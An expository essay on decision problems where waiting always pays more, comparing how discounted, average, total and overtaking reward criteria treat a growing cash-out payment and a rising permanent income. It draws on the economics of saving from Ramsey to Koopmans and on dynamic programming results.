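# When waiting always pays more: endless-delay problems under discounted, average, total and overtaking reward

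## Two waiting problems and four ways to score a policy

In some decision problems, whatever day an agent picks for acting, the next day would have been better, yet an agent that never acts gets nothing. Such problems arise in economics, the mathematics of sequential decisions, philosophy and the design of artificial agents. Much of the puzzle depends on what "better" means, because comparing two courses of action over an unlimited number of days requires a way of adding up their rewards, and there are several respectable ways. Two small problems are enough to show how these differ. In one, a single payment grows until the agent takes it. In the other, the agent can always delay the start of a permanent income to get a higher one.

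### The cash-out problem

On each day t, starting from day 0, the agent may take a payment g(t), which ends the problem, or wait until the next day, when the payment will be larger. There is no deadline. An agent that never takes the payment receives 0.

No date is best, because g(t+1) is larger than g(t) for every t, so the agent could always collect more by waiting another day. An agent that waits for ever collects nothing, which is worse than cashing on any date with a positive payment.

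How fast the payment grows will matter a good deal, so it helps to fix three growth rules.

| Rule | g(t) | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 10 | Gain from one more day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1 − 2^(−t) | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1023/1024 | half the previous day's gain |
| Linear | t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | always 1 |
| Exponential, here with r = 0.1 | (1+r)^t | 1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | always a fraction r of the payment |

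Under the bounded rule the payment creeps towards 1 and never gets there. Under the linear rule it passes every number eventually, though each step counts for less in proportion: going from day 1 to day 2 doubles the payment, and going from day 100 to day 101 adds one per cent. Under the exponential rule the proportional gain never fades. (With the bounded and the linear rule, cashing on day 0 also pays 0 and so ties with never cashing. Every later date beats both.)

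### The rising-income problem

Here the agent starts at level 1 on day 0. At level n it can either accept an income of n/(n+1) a day forever, starting that day, or receive 0 that day and move up to level n+1. The offers rise through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, but never reach 1. An agent that always moves up receives 0 every day.

In this problem, unlike the cash-out problem, the agent gives up a day's income each time it moves up a level. Moving from level 1 to level 2 means giving up 1/2 today and gaining 1/6 on every later day, so the agent recovers the loss after three days at the higher income. At level n the sacrifice is n/(n+1) and the daily gain is 1/((n+1)(n+2)), so the agent needs n(n+2) days to break even. That is 120 days at level 10 and 10,200 days at level 100. The break-even time grows with n but is always finite, and the income continues forever, so each step up eventually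 yields a net gain.

Derman (1966), in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes*, stated the problem in terms of costs and credited it to Ashok Maitra's 1964 doctoral thesis. The agent pays one unit a day while it climbs. If it stops at level i, it pays a smaller amount w(i) every day afterwards, and w(i) shrinks towards zero as i rises. Setting w(i) = 1/(i+1) and subtracting every cost from 1 gives the incomes above. *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, uses rewards instead, with an income of 1 − 1/i at level i. This is the same problem with an extra level at the bottom where the income is zero. In both versions the income starts the day after the agent stops climbing, whereas here it starts the same day.

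### States, actions and policies

Mathematicians treat problems like these as Markov decision processes (the MDPs of the slides' title). *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) describes them as having a set of possible states and a set of actions. At each time, the agent observes the state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. How the agent reached the current state doesn't affect what can happen next.

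In the cash-out problem, the state has to record the day, because the payment depends on it, and whether the agent has already cashed. The states are "day 0, not cashed", "day 1, not cashed" and so on, plus a single state "cashed", in which nothing more happens. The actions are to cash and to wait. Cashing on day t brings a reward of g(t), and every other day brings 0. In the rising-income problem, the IISc slides draw the states in two rows. One row contains the levels at which the agent is still free to choose, and the other contains, for each level, a state in which the agent has accepted that level's income for good. Both problems have infinitely many states, whereas many of the field's theorems, including Jonsson's main results, assume finitely many.

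A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. Examples are "cash on day 10", "accept at level 7" and "wait on every day", which is the never-acting policy. A policy may depend on the whole past, and it may be random, such as "toss a coin each morning and cash on heads". Rewards then become expected rewards, which are averages weighted by probability. The lecture notes *Stochastic Decision Theory* (Núñez-Queija, 2009) define a policy in this general form, as a list of probabilities for each action given everything that has happened so far.

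A stationary policy is much simpler because it depends only on the present state. "Accept at level 7" and "cash on day 10" are both stationary, because the level and the day are part of the state in their respective problems. The agent never returns to a day or level at which it waited, so remembering the past doesn't help in either problem. Memory matters in a variant, also in the IISc slides, where the agent can collect a level's income for a while and then resume climbing. For example, the policy "collect n times at level n, then move up" is not stationary, because the agent must count how often it has collected, and the level doesn't include that count.

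Every deterministic policy in the two problems amounts to choosing when to act, or never acting. If the agent cashes on day t, its rewards are t zeros, then g(t), then zeros forever. If it accepts at level n, its rewards are n − 1 zeros, then n/(n+1) every day forever. If it never acts, its rewards are all zeros. Scoring a policy means scoring its sequence of rewards.

### Four criteria

Write x(t) for the reward on day t, or the expected reward where chance comes in, and S(T) for the running total over the first T days:

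S(T) = x(0) + x(1) + … + x(T−1)

We can practice on two short reward streams. Stream A gives 0, 2 and 4 on days 0, 1 and 2, and stream B gives 3, 0 and 0. Both give 0 on every later day.

**The discounted sum** gives each reward a weight that shrinks with delay. One fixes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and computes

x(0) + γ·x(1) + γ²·x(2) + γ³·x(3) + …

With γ = 1/2, stream A scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and stream B scores 3, so B wins. With γ = 0.9, stream A scores 1.8 + 3.24 = 5.04 and stream B still scores 3, so A wins. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of γ. If the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. If they grow as fast as the weights shrink, the sum can be infinite. *Generalized Models of Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis by Neustroev (2022), describes a problem in which one action earns more than the other every day, yet both discounted sums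 are infinite, so the criterion ranks the two policies equally.

**Total reward** is the unweighted sum of all rewards, the limit of S(T) as T grows. Stream A scores 6 and stream B scores 3. This criterion can fail when a stream never stops. Núñez-Queija points out that if every state brings at least some fixed positive reward, the total is infinite for every strategy, so the criterion is of little use for comparing them. A sum such as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no limit.

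**Average reward** is the long-run reward per day. The running average after T days is S(T)/T, and the criterion takes its limit inferior:

lim inf S(T)/T, as T goes to infinity

Stream A averages 2 a day over its three days, and stream B averages 1. Only zeros follow, so each stream's total stays fixed as the number of days grows, and both long-run averages are 0. After 100 days, stream A's average is 0.06 a day. If each stream instead repeated every three days, the long-run averages would be 2 and 1.

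The definition uses a limit inferior because a running average may never settle. The IISc slides give an example with two states, one that brings 2 a day and one that brings −2. The agent spends one day in the good state, three in the bad one, nine in the good one, and so on, tripling the stay each time. The running average is exactly −1 at the end of each bad stretch and slightly above 1 at the end of each good stretch, with the excess shrinking toward zero. The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, here −1, and the limit superior is the highest, here 1. Núñez-Queija uses the limit superior of the reward, the generous reading, while Jonsson uses a limit inferior, the cautious one. The choice matters little in the two waiting problems. Under any policy without coin tosses, the daily reward is constant from some day on, so the running average has an ordinary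 limit and both readings give the same number.

**Overtaking** gives no score to a single stream. It compares two streams by their running totals, day after day. One policy overtakes another if, from some day on, its running total stays ahead by at least a fixed positive amount, or in symbols

lim inf [S_A(T) − S_B(T)] > 0, as T goes to infinity

Stream A's running total is 0, then 2, then stays at 6, while stream B's is always 3. A trails by 3, then by 1, and then leads by 3 for good. So A overtakes B, and B's early lead doesn't affect the comparison.

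Overtaking compares policies in pairs, and it can leave a pair unranked. Jonsson gives a small example, a variation on one by Denardo and Miller. With convenient numbers, one stream is 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other is 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The running total of the first stream is ahead by 1 after an odd number of days and behind by 1 after an even number, so neither stream overtakes the other. Whether either choice is optimal depends on the definition. Jonsson calls a policy overtaking optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy, meaning that the limit inferior of its lead is never below zero. By that standard, an agent choosing between these two streams has no optimal choice. Much of the literature on economic growth uses a weaker standard, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy beats it, so both choices are optimal.

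### The supremum, and coming close to it

When a criterion gives each policy a number, the best policy is the one with the highest number, but there may be no such policy. The supremum is the smallest number that no policy exceeds, and it is a maximum only if some policy reaches it. Neustroev defines an optimal policy as one that attains the supremum, then gives a problem that has none. The problem has one state, the actions are the whole numbers from 1 up, and action a brings a reward of 1 − 1/a. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy scores less than 10, but some score arbitrarily close to it. Adding 1 to any action a policy chooses raises its score, so no policy is best. Núñez-Queija likewise looks for a strategy that attains the supremum "if it exists".

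The cash-out problem with the bounded rule is the simplest example of this. Each date's score is its payment, 1 − 2^(−t). Every payment is below 1, but the payments approach 1 as t grows, so their supremum is 1 and no date attains it. An agent that waits 10 days receives 1023/1024, which is 1/1024 below the supremum.

A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within a chosen small amount, epsilon, of the supremum. A smaller epsilon requires a longer wait, but under the bounded rule 20 days are enough to come within a millionth. For many purposes, such a policy is as good as a best policy would be if one existed. The problem does not determine which epsilon to choose.

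Under the linear and exponential rules the payments have no upper limit, so the supremum is infinite and the payment on any date falls infinitely short of it. The nearest substitute for a near-optimal date is a target payment. An agent that wants more than 1,000 must wait 1,001 days under the linear rule and 73 days under the exponential rule with r = 0.1. The agent can meet any finite target, but it could always have set a higher one.

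### Three questions to put to each criterion

A best policy under a criterion is one that attains the supremum or, for overtaking, is at least as good as every other policy. Epsilon-optimal policies may exist even when no best policy does, so whether each exists is a separate question.

Another question is whether the never-acting policy is best, possibly tied with policies that collect something. If no policy is best under a criterion, then never acting isn't best either.

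Knowing how a criterion ranks whole policies does not settle when, if ever, an agent that applies the criterion afresh each day will act. Each morning the agent compares acting now with waiting, so it needs a value for waiting. It might use the supremum of what it could still obtain from tomorrow on, as in the Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving decision problems one step at a time. Or it might predict what it will actually do tomorrow and count only the reward from that. The two values differ whenever the agent will collect less than it could.

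## Endless saving and the overtaking criterion, 1928 to 1970

Economists first encountered the problem of endless delay in the theory of saving. A nation that saves consumes less now so that it can consume more later, and if that exchange is always worth making again, the nation never consumes. The overtaking criterion grew out of economists' attempts to compare saving plans with no end date.

### Ramsey's ceiling on enjoyment

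In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, assuming that the community lasts forever with a constant population. He refused to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". Without that discounting, any steady positive level of utility adds up to an infinite total over time. Most of the alternatives also have infinite totals, so he could not choose among them by comparing totals.

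Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a ceiling on enjoyment. He argued that economic causes alone could never raise the rate of enjoyment above some finite level. He called the highest obtainable rate Bliss and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If Bliss is 8 units of utility a year, a nation that enjoys 3 units a year for ten years and 8 ever after falls short by 50 units in all. A nation that enjoys 7 units a year forever falls short by only 1 unit a year, but its total shortfall is infinite. So any plan that reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, is infinitely better than a plan that settles below it.

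John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to find the best plan. Suppose the nation saves z pounds in a year, and consider what happens if it saves one pound less. It then needs an extra 1/z of a year to reach the same stock of capital, so its whole approach to Bliss slips by that much. The delay costs (B − U)/z, where U is the present rate of enjoyment. The gain is u, the utility of one more pound of consumption. On the best plan the two are equal, which gives

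z · u = B − U

Ramsey illustrated the rule with invented figures for a family on £500 a year. Spending £200 gives 3 units of utility, Bliss is 8 units, and at £200 an extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit. The family should save £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 3 units and Bliss. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. It is still less than the whole income, because faster saving brings Bliss nearer but reduces enjoyment today, and both effects are finite.

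Ramsey's device does not help with the rising-income problem, where the ceiling is an income of 1 a day. An agent that accepts at level n falls short by 1 on each day of climbing and by 1/(n+1) on every day afterwards, so its total shortfall is infinite for every n. Ramsey's nation can keep growing while it consumes, so a single plan can close the gap, but an agent that accepts an income makes its gap permanent.

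### Chakravarty's doubt

According to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found Ramsey's mathematics persuasive, and Ramsey's paper was forgotten for about thirty-five years. Sukhamoy Chakravarty was one of the economists who returned to the subject. In *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (1960), a report that preceded his 1962 *Econometrica* article of nearly the same title, he asked whether a best plan exists. If many feasible plans have infinite sums of utility, the sum cannot rank them, so there is nothing to maximize.

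Chakravarty's main example was a model by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, in which each unit of capital always yields the same output and the planner does not discount. Tinbergen's solution was to consume only the subsistence amount forever. Chakravarty explained that, at every level of consumption, the extra product over an infinite future more than makes up for what the nation loses by not consuming today. Without a subsistence minimum, the nation would save everything.

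Chakravarty then solved the problem with a last date T and let T grow. For each finite T there is a best plan. As T increases, the nation puts off consumption above subsistence for longer, and the best plans converge to a limit in which it never consumes more than subsistence. This limit is the worst plan, since it gives the lowest utility at every moment.

The same thing happens in the two waiting problems. If the cash-out problem has a known last day, the best policy is to wait until that day and cash. Move the last day back and the agent waits longer, and in the limit it never cashes. In the rising-income problem with T days in all, accepting at level n brings

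(T − n + 1) · n/(n+1)

which is largest when n is about √(T+2) − 1. With 98 days, the agent should accept at level 9 and collect 81. With 9,998 days, it should accept at level 99 and collect 9,801. Climbing takes up a smaller and smaller fraction of the time, but the best level still rises without limit, so the limiting policy is to climb forever and collect nothing.

Chakravarty also doubted Ramsey's device. Suppose utility is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so that no finite consumption reaches Bliss. If consumption grows by a constant amount each year, the yearly shortfalls shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has an infinite sum, so a nation can get ever closer to Bliss and still have an infinite total shortfall. Whether a best plan exists then depends on how fast the economy can grow.

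### Koopmans and the smallest workable discount rate

The Dutch-American economist Tjalling Koopmans took up the question at a conference in the Vatican in October 1963. In *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (1965), he assumed that population grows at a constant rate and that capital has diminishing returns. He described the work as a set of "logical experiments" in which one chooses a criterion, applies it to a simple economy and sees what it leads to.

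Koopmans replaced Bliss with the golden rule, the highest consumption per person that the economy can maintain forever. He measured each plan by its total deviation from golden-rule utility. If the planner counts utility per head and does not discount, a best plan exists, and under it consumption and capital per person move steadily towards the golden rule. Any plan whose deviations do not add up to a finite number falls infinitely far behind, so the planner can discard it.

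A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a planner marks down future utility, so a rate of zero corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Koopmans found that zero is the smallest rate for which his model has an optimal path. A negative rate would give later utility more weight than earlier utility.

A negative discount rate can follow from wanting every person to count equally. Counting utility per head gives a generation of ten million the same weight as a generation of one million, so a planner who wants to treat people equally must multiply each generation's utility per head by its size. When the population grows, these weights rise over time exactly as they would under a negative discount rate. Koopmans concluded that if the population grows indefinitely, there seemed to be no way to give equal weight to everyone who will ever live. He took this as a sign that, when the future has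 no end, mathematics restricts which ethical principles a planner can adopt.

### The splurge that nobody takes

In 1967 Koopmans called this failure the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains the mechanism for a planner who gives every person equal weight, in a society whose population grows at a constant rate. Capital is useful to this planner because it produces output every year and because the society can at some point run it down and consume it, which is the splurge.

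If everyone in a society at the golden rule consumes a little less today, the society builds up a little extra capital per person. It must keep investing to maintain that extra amount per person as the population grows, but the extra output from the capital just about covers this investment, so almost no further cut in consumption is needed. The society can then consume the extra capital at any later date, and the extra consumption per person will be about as large as the original sacrifice.

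If generations count equally regardless of size, this is a bad deal. Because marginal utility diminishes, a person loses more utility by giving up a unit of consumption than they would get from an extra one. Suppose each person loses 1.1 units of utility in the sacrifice and gains 0.9 in the splurge. Delay does not change these figures, so the society should not make the sacrifice.

If people count equally and the population grows by 2 per cent a year, about 1.24 people are alive 11 years later for every person who made the sacrifice. Their splurge is worth 0.9 × 1.24 = 1.12, which exceeds the sacrifice of 1.1. After 35 years the population has doubled and the splurge is worth 1.8. After 100 years it is worth 6.5. A later splurge is always worth more because more people enjoy it, and its value has no upper limit, so the society never takes it. Saving more at the outset also improves every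 plan, so in the limit the society saves everything.

The splurge is a cash-out problem with the exponential rule, with the population growth rate in place of r. Ramsey had noticed the finite version, in which an individual with a long but limited life saves at first and later has a period of what he called "splashing". The individual has to splash because life ends, whereas Koopmans's society has no last year to force the splurge.

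Shiell proposes to remove the temptation by ruling out every plan in which consumption per person ever falls. This excludes splurges, because consumption must fall after them, and in the best remaining plan consumption rises steadily to the golden rule. The drawback is that the planner must sometimes reject a plan that makes some people better off and no one worse off. The ban does not help with the rising-income problem, where the temptation is a permanent improvement and income never falls under any policy.

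### The logarithmic saver

The same slide towards saving everything can occur with a single saver and no population growth. The saver has wealth W and eats c of it today, and the rest grows by a constant factor R overnight. Each day's utility is log c, discounted by a factor γ per day.

To find the best plan, first ask what wealth is worth. Doubling W allows the saver to double consumption on every day, which adds log 2 to each day's utility. The daily weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ). The value of wealth W is therefore log W/(1 − γ) plus a constant. Today the saver chooses c to maximize

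log c + γ/(1 − γ) · log(W − c)

where R is missing because it only adds a constant. An extra unit eaten today adds 1/c, and an extra unit kept adds γ/((1 − γ)(W − c)). These are equal when c = (1 − γ)W.

So the saver eats a fixed share of wealth, 1 − γ, every day, whatever the return. That share is 10 per cent at γ = 0.9, 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. Each of these plans is sensible, but as γ approaches 1 the share approaches 0, and the limiting plan is never to eat. No plan is worse, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

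Ramsey worked out a related case that shows why a ceiling on utility matters. In this case, marginal utility is proportional to y^(−α), where y is consumption out of the income from capital and α is greater than 1. A saver who does not discount the future then saves a constant share of that income, 1/α, which is half when α = 2 and about 91 per cent when α = 1.1. For every α above 1, utility has a ceiling and the saver consumes something. When α = 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling, and the share saved reaches 100 per cent.

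### Overtaking, strong and weak

Ramsey needed Bliss as a benchmark from which to measure deviations, and Koopmans needed the golden rule. In 1965 the economists Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi each proposed the overtaking criterion, which needs no benchmark and compares running totals of utility. As Shiell puts it, this replaces the infinite problem with an endless series of finite ones. One plan overtakes another if its total is higher in all of them from some point onward.

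The mathematician David Gale gave the criterion a sharper form in 1967. A plan is optimal if, for every rival,

lim sup [S_rival(T) − S_plan(T)] ≤ 0, as T goes to infinity

Any lead that a rival takes over the plan must die away. This is the standard that Jonsson calls overtaking optimality. William Brock proposed a weaker condition in 1970, under which a plan is weakly maximal if, for every rival,

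lim inf [S_rival(T) − S_plan(T)] ≤ 0, as T goes to infinity

A plan passes Brock's test if no rival overtakes it. A rival may keep taking the lead, as long as it also keeps losing it or the lead shrinks towards zero. Any plan that passes Gale's test also passes Brock's, and the two tests give different results only when some plans keep trading the lead.

### Verdicts on the two waiting problems

In the cash-out problem, suppose one agent cashes on day t and another on day t+1. On the evening of day t, the first agent is ahead by g(t). The next day the second agent cashes and takes a lead of g(t+1) − g(t), which lasts forever because neither agent receives anything more.

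| Rule | Lead of day t+1 over day t | Lead of day 11 over day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 2^(−(t+1)) | 1/2048 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, r = 0.1 | r(1+r)^t | 0.26 |

The lead is positive in every row, and a positive lead of any size is enough for the next date to overtake the current one. No date is therefore optimal in Gale's sense or weakly maximal in Brock's. Never cashing also fails both criteria, because every date with a positive payment overtakes it.

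Randomizing the cashing date does not produce an optimal policy. If a randomized policy has a finite expected payment, the agent can raise it by putting off every cashing date by one day. Under the linear and exponential rules, a randomized policy can have an infinite expected payment, but another policy that puts more probability on late dates will then overtake it by a margin that grows without limit. Such a policy always exists because for any probability distribution there is another with a fatter tail.

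In the rising-income problem, an agent that accepted at level 2 is 16 ahead of one that accepted at level 1 after 100 days, and the gap keeps widening. Higher levels take longer to break even, but the overtaking criterion does not depend on how long a plan takes to get ahead. Level n+1 therefore overtakes level n for every n, and every level overtakes never accepting, so again no policy is best in either sense.

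The overtaking criterion ranks every pair of deterministic policies in this problem, although it can leave streams unranked in others. A later date beats an earlier one, and any date with a positive payment beats never acting. Never acting is therefore the worst policy, and there is no best one. Replacing Gale's version of the criterion with Brock's weaker one doesn't change this, because it helps only when the cumulative rewards of rival policies keep overtaking each other.

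### Gale's cake

Gale also gave a problem in which delay helps even though nothing grows. An agent has one cake, which never spoils, and an unlimited number of days to eat it. Each extra bite on the same day brings less pleasure than the one before. The agent must decide how much to eat each day.

If eating an amount c gives utility c/(1+c), then eating a whole cake of size 1 in one day gives 1/2. Splitting it equally over two days gives a total of 2/3, and over ten days 10/11. With N equal slices the total is N/(N+1), the same sequence as the incomes in the rising-income problem. The supremum is 1, and no plan reaches it. As N grows, the slices shrink towards nothing, and the limiting plan is to eat nothing, which has total utility 0.

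Under the overtaking criterion, no plan is optimal or even weakly maximal. An agent can't eat the same positive amount every day forever, because the cake would run out. So if the agent eats at all, it must eat more on one day than on another. Moving a little cake from the larger slice to the smaller one raises the total reward by a fixed amount, so the revised plan overtakes the original. Eating nothing is overtaken by every plan in which the agent eats.

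Gale's problem mirrors the cash-out problem, except that the agent gains by cutting the payment into smaller pieces instead of delaying a single payment further.

The undiscounted logarithmic saver faces a cake-eating problem. If we measure each day's consumption by the day-0 wealth needed to pay for it, eating c on day t uses up x = c/R^t of the original stock, so log c = log x + t log R. The second term is the same for every plan, so the return on wealth doesn't affect the comparison, and the only choice is how thinly to spread a fixed stock W. A saver who eats a smaller share of wealth each day eventually has a higher running total of log consumption than one who eats a larger share. Eating 5 per cent overtakes eating 10 per cent after 27 days, and 0.5 per cent overtakes 1 per cent after 277 days.

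### Could a society really be trapped?

Economists have used the splurge paradox to defend discounting, arguing that a society that gave the future full weight would invest nearly everything and never enjoy it. Rendall (2018) rejects this argument in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*. He holds that a society of undiscounted utilitarians could never get trapped in endless saving, whether each generation succeeded in following the theory or merely tried to. In a related paper, *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, he supports this by arguing that a moral prescription must apply to everyone in the same position. If we ought to invest nearly all our income, then so ought every later generation, and the result would be perpetual poverty, which no plausible theory could require.

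Rendall is right about the generations that succeed. Endless saving corresponds to never acting, which the overtaking criterion ranks below acting on any date with a positive payment. A society that saves forever has therefore not done what undiscounted utilitarianism recommends. But this doesn't show that the theory recommends any other plan, because every other plan is overtaken too.

If each generation decides for itself, then also no pattern of behaviour, with or without coin tosses, has every generation choosing correctly given what its successors will do. Suppose one did. The generation on day t+1 can cash and get g(t+1), so if it chooses correctly, society ends up with at least that much. This is more than g(t), so the generation on day t should wait. The same reasoning applies on every day, so no one ever cashes. But then waiting is worth nothing, and the generation on day t should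 have cashed.

Generations that merely try can be trapped if each counts on its successors to do the best they could. Suppose each generation reasons that the next could cash for more, and assumes that it will. Each then waits, and the society never cashes. Rendall says this trap cannot occur, but it requires only that every generation make the same mistake. Rendall's claim does hold for generations that learn from the past. If a generation looked at the record, saw that a thousand predecessors had left the payment to someone else, and concluded that its successors would do the same, it would cash at once.

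Rendall also questions the premise that investments keep growing. He doubts that we would be significantly better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. If returns on material investment fade over the centuries, then g(t) stops rising at some point and the agent has a best date. That would resolve the paradox for actual societies, but not the two waiting problems, where payments rise by definition.

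Rendall thinks the real problem is that we can't foresee the end of the world, and without a date for it we can't use undiscounted utilitarianism to decide how much to save. In the rising-income problem, for example, an agent that expects 98 days should stop at level 9, and one that expects 9,998 days should stop at level 99. Rendall accepts discounting as a defensible response, provided it is combined with a rule against risking catastrophe. His diagnosis fits a world that will end on some unknown day. If there is no last day, an agent that knew this for certain would still find every level worse than the next, so foresight wouldn't help.

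## Discounting, from the 1960s: when it sets a date and when it does not

Under the overtaking criterion neither waiting problem has a best date, because a later gain counts in full however long the agent waits for it. Discounting reduces the weight of the payment by the same proportion each day, so the agent should stop once the payment's daily growth no longer makes up for the reduction. Some payments always grow fast enough to make up for it, and for them discounting does not set a date either.

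Ramsey rejected discounting on ethical grounds, but mathematicians studying sequential decisions in the 1960s often used it in their models. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), the statistician David Blackwell described an agent who observes a system once a day, with finitely many states and actions. He valued the income from the system by its discounted sum.

### Blackwell's guarantee

In 1965 Blackwell turned to problems with infinitely many states, such as the two waiting problems. Hordijk (1973) gives the result in *A Sufficient Condition for the Existence of an Optimal Policy*. If rewards are bounded, each state offers finitely many actions, and the discount factor γ is fixed below 1, then some stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state.

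The argument starts with any bounded guess at the value of each state. Each round replaces the guess for a state with the maximum, over actions, of the reward now plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, they differ by at most 10γ after one round, because the old guess enters only through the next state, where γ multiplies it. With γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 3.7 after 100 rounds and 0.0005 after 1,000. Every bounded starting guess therefore leads to the same values, and these satisfy the Bellman equation.

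In each state, the policy takes an action that attains the maximum in that equation. Such an action exists because there are only finitely many. After an agent has followed the policy for T days, the part of its starting value that it has not yet collected is γ^T times the value of the state it has reached. If no daily reward exceeds M, no state is worth more than M/(1 − γ), so the uncollected part is at most γ^T · M/(1 − γ). This bound goes to zero as T grows, so the agent collects the full value. No other policy collects more, because the values already assume the best action in every state.

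Each condition matters. Neustroev's one-state problem, where action a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, has no best policy because it has infinitely many actions. Hordijk also notes that a best policy may not exist if the rewards have no limit.

The rising-income problem and the cash-out problem with the bounded rule meet all the conditions. Each has two actions and no reward above 1, so each has a best policy for every γ below 1. Never acting cannot be the best policy, because it earns 0.

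The linear rule does not meet the conditions, because its payments have no upper limit. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, replaced the limit on rewards with weaker conditions, chiefly a limit on how far the next day's expected reward can differ from today's. An income that rises by 1 a day satisfies this. The cash-out problem does not, because an agent that waits on day t receives 0 and can receive t + 1 the next day. The linear rule can still be settled directly. The weight γ^t shrinks exponentially while the payment grows only linearly, so the score of cashing on day t falls towards zero for large t. Some date must therefore have the highest score.

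### The one-step test

An agent that cashes on day t scores γ^t · g(t). One that cashes a day later scores γ^(t+1) · g(t+1). Dividing both by γ^t shows that waiting one more day is better exactly when

γ · g(t+1) > g(t)

With γ = 0.99, the agent should wait as long as the payment is about to grow by more than 1/99, or about 1.01 per cent.

The weights no longer depend on how many days have passed. An agent on day 50 therefore ranks the remaining dates as it did on day 0, and a plan that was best at the start stays best as the days pass. If the weights are not exponential, the agent's ranking can change over time.

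The test compares only today with tomorrow, so it can give the wrong answer. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the payments are 10, 11 and 15 on days 0, 1 and 2, with hardly any growth afterwards. On day 0 the test favours cashing, because 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 is less than 10. But waiting two days would give the agent 0.81 × 15 = 12.15.

This cannot happen if the payment's proportional growth, g(t+1)/g(t), never increases over time. A longer wait consists of one-day waits, and if the first isn't worthwhile, none of the later ones is either. All three growth rules have this property. Under the bounded and linear rules the agent eventually stops, while under the exponential rule the test has the same result every day.

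### The dates at a discount factor of 0.99

Under the linear rule, the agent should wait while 0.99 · (t + 1) > t, that is, while t < 99. Days 99 and 100 tie at about 36.6, compared with 30.2 for day 50 and 26.8 for day 200.

The bounded rule sets a much earlier date. The payment grows by 1.6 per cent overnight from 31/32 on day 5, but by only 0.8 per cent from 63/64 on day 6. Day 6 is therefore best, with a score of about 0.927.

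In the rising-income problem, an income of n/(n+1) a day has a discounted value of n/(n+1) divided by 1 − γ, or 100 · n/(n+1) at γ = 0.99. The agent can treat this as a single payment received on the day it accepts. Moving up from level n raises the payment by the fraction 1/(n(n+2)), so the agent should move up while n(n+2), the break-even time in days, is less than 99. At level 9 it is exactly 99, so levels 9 and 10 tie. Accepting at either is worth about 83.0 at the start, compared with 50 for accepting at level 1. An income of 1 a day from the start would be worth 100, but no policy can obtain it.

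In all of these cases, an agent that repeats the test each morning eventually acts. Under the linear rule, it waits through day 98, is indifferent on day 99 and, if still waiting on day 100, strictly prefers to cash, since 0.99 × 101 = 99.99, which is less than 100. Valuing waiting by the best the agent could still obtain gives the same result as valuing it by what the agent will actually do, because the agent will obtain the best.

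### A daily chance of losing the prize

An agent may use a discount factor even if it doesn't mind waiting. Suppose that each night there is a 1 per cent chance that the prize disappears. The chance that it survives t nights is 0.99^t, so a plan to cash on day t has an expected payment of 0.99^t · g(t), which is also its score with a discount factor of 0.99. Under the linear rule, an agent that plans to cash on day 99 has a 37 per cent chance of receiving 99 and otherwise receives nothing. Rendall objected that a planner who does not discount needs to know when the world will end, but a planner who treats the discount factor as a chance of survival needs only the daily chance that it ends.

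*An optimal stopping paradox*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes the same situation as a puzzle. A company's value grows by a constant amount per day, the company has a constant chance of shutting down, and the owner must decide when to sell. Because the growth and the risk never change, the owner seems to face the same problem at every moment. An owner who waits at the start would then wait forever and receive nothing. The author considers six replies, including discounting, a finite lifetime and sticking to an earlier plan, and finds none satisfactory.

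Let the company gain b in value per day and let α be the rate at which it risks shutting down. It survives for t days with probability e^(−αt), so the expected proceeds from selling at time t are

b · t · e^(−αt)

This rises until t = 1/α and falls afterwards. If α is 1 per cent a day, the best date is day 100.

The argument wrongly assumes that the owner always faces the same problem. The growth and the risk stay the same, but the amount the owner could lose increases. If the company gains $1,000 a day, it is worth $50,000 on day 50, and a 1 per cent risk costs the owner $500 a day on average, so the owner should wait. On day 100 the expected loss is $1,000 a day, the same as the gain, and on day 200 it is twice the gain.

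The author mentions the plan of selling at the best date but thinks carrying it out would be irrational if the company had survived until then. In fact, an owner who looks only to the future on day 100 would sell, because the company is worth $100,000 and waiting another 50 days would bring an expected $91,000.

The other replies work better than the post's author allows. An owner with a finite lifetime should sell on day 100, or on the last day if that comes first, so the best date is day 100 for any longer lifetime. Discounting at 1 per cent a day on top of the risk brings the date forward to day 50. If the value grew like t³, a harder case mentioned in the post, the best date without discounting would be day 300.

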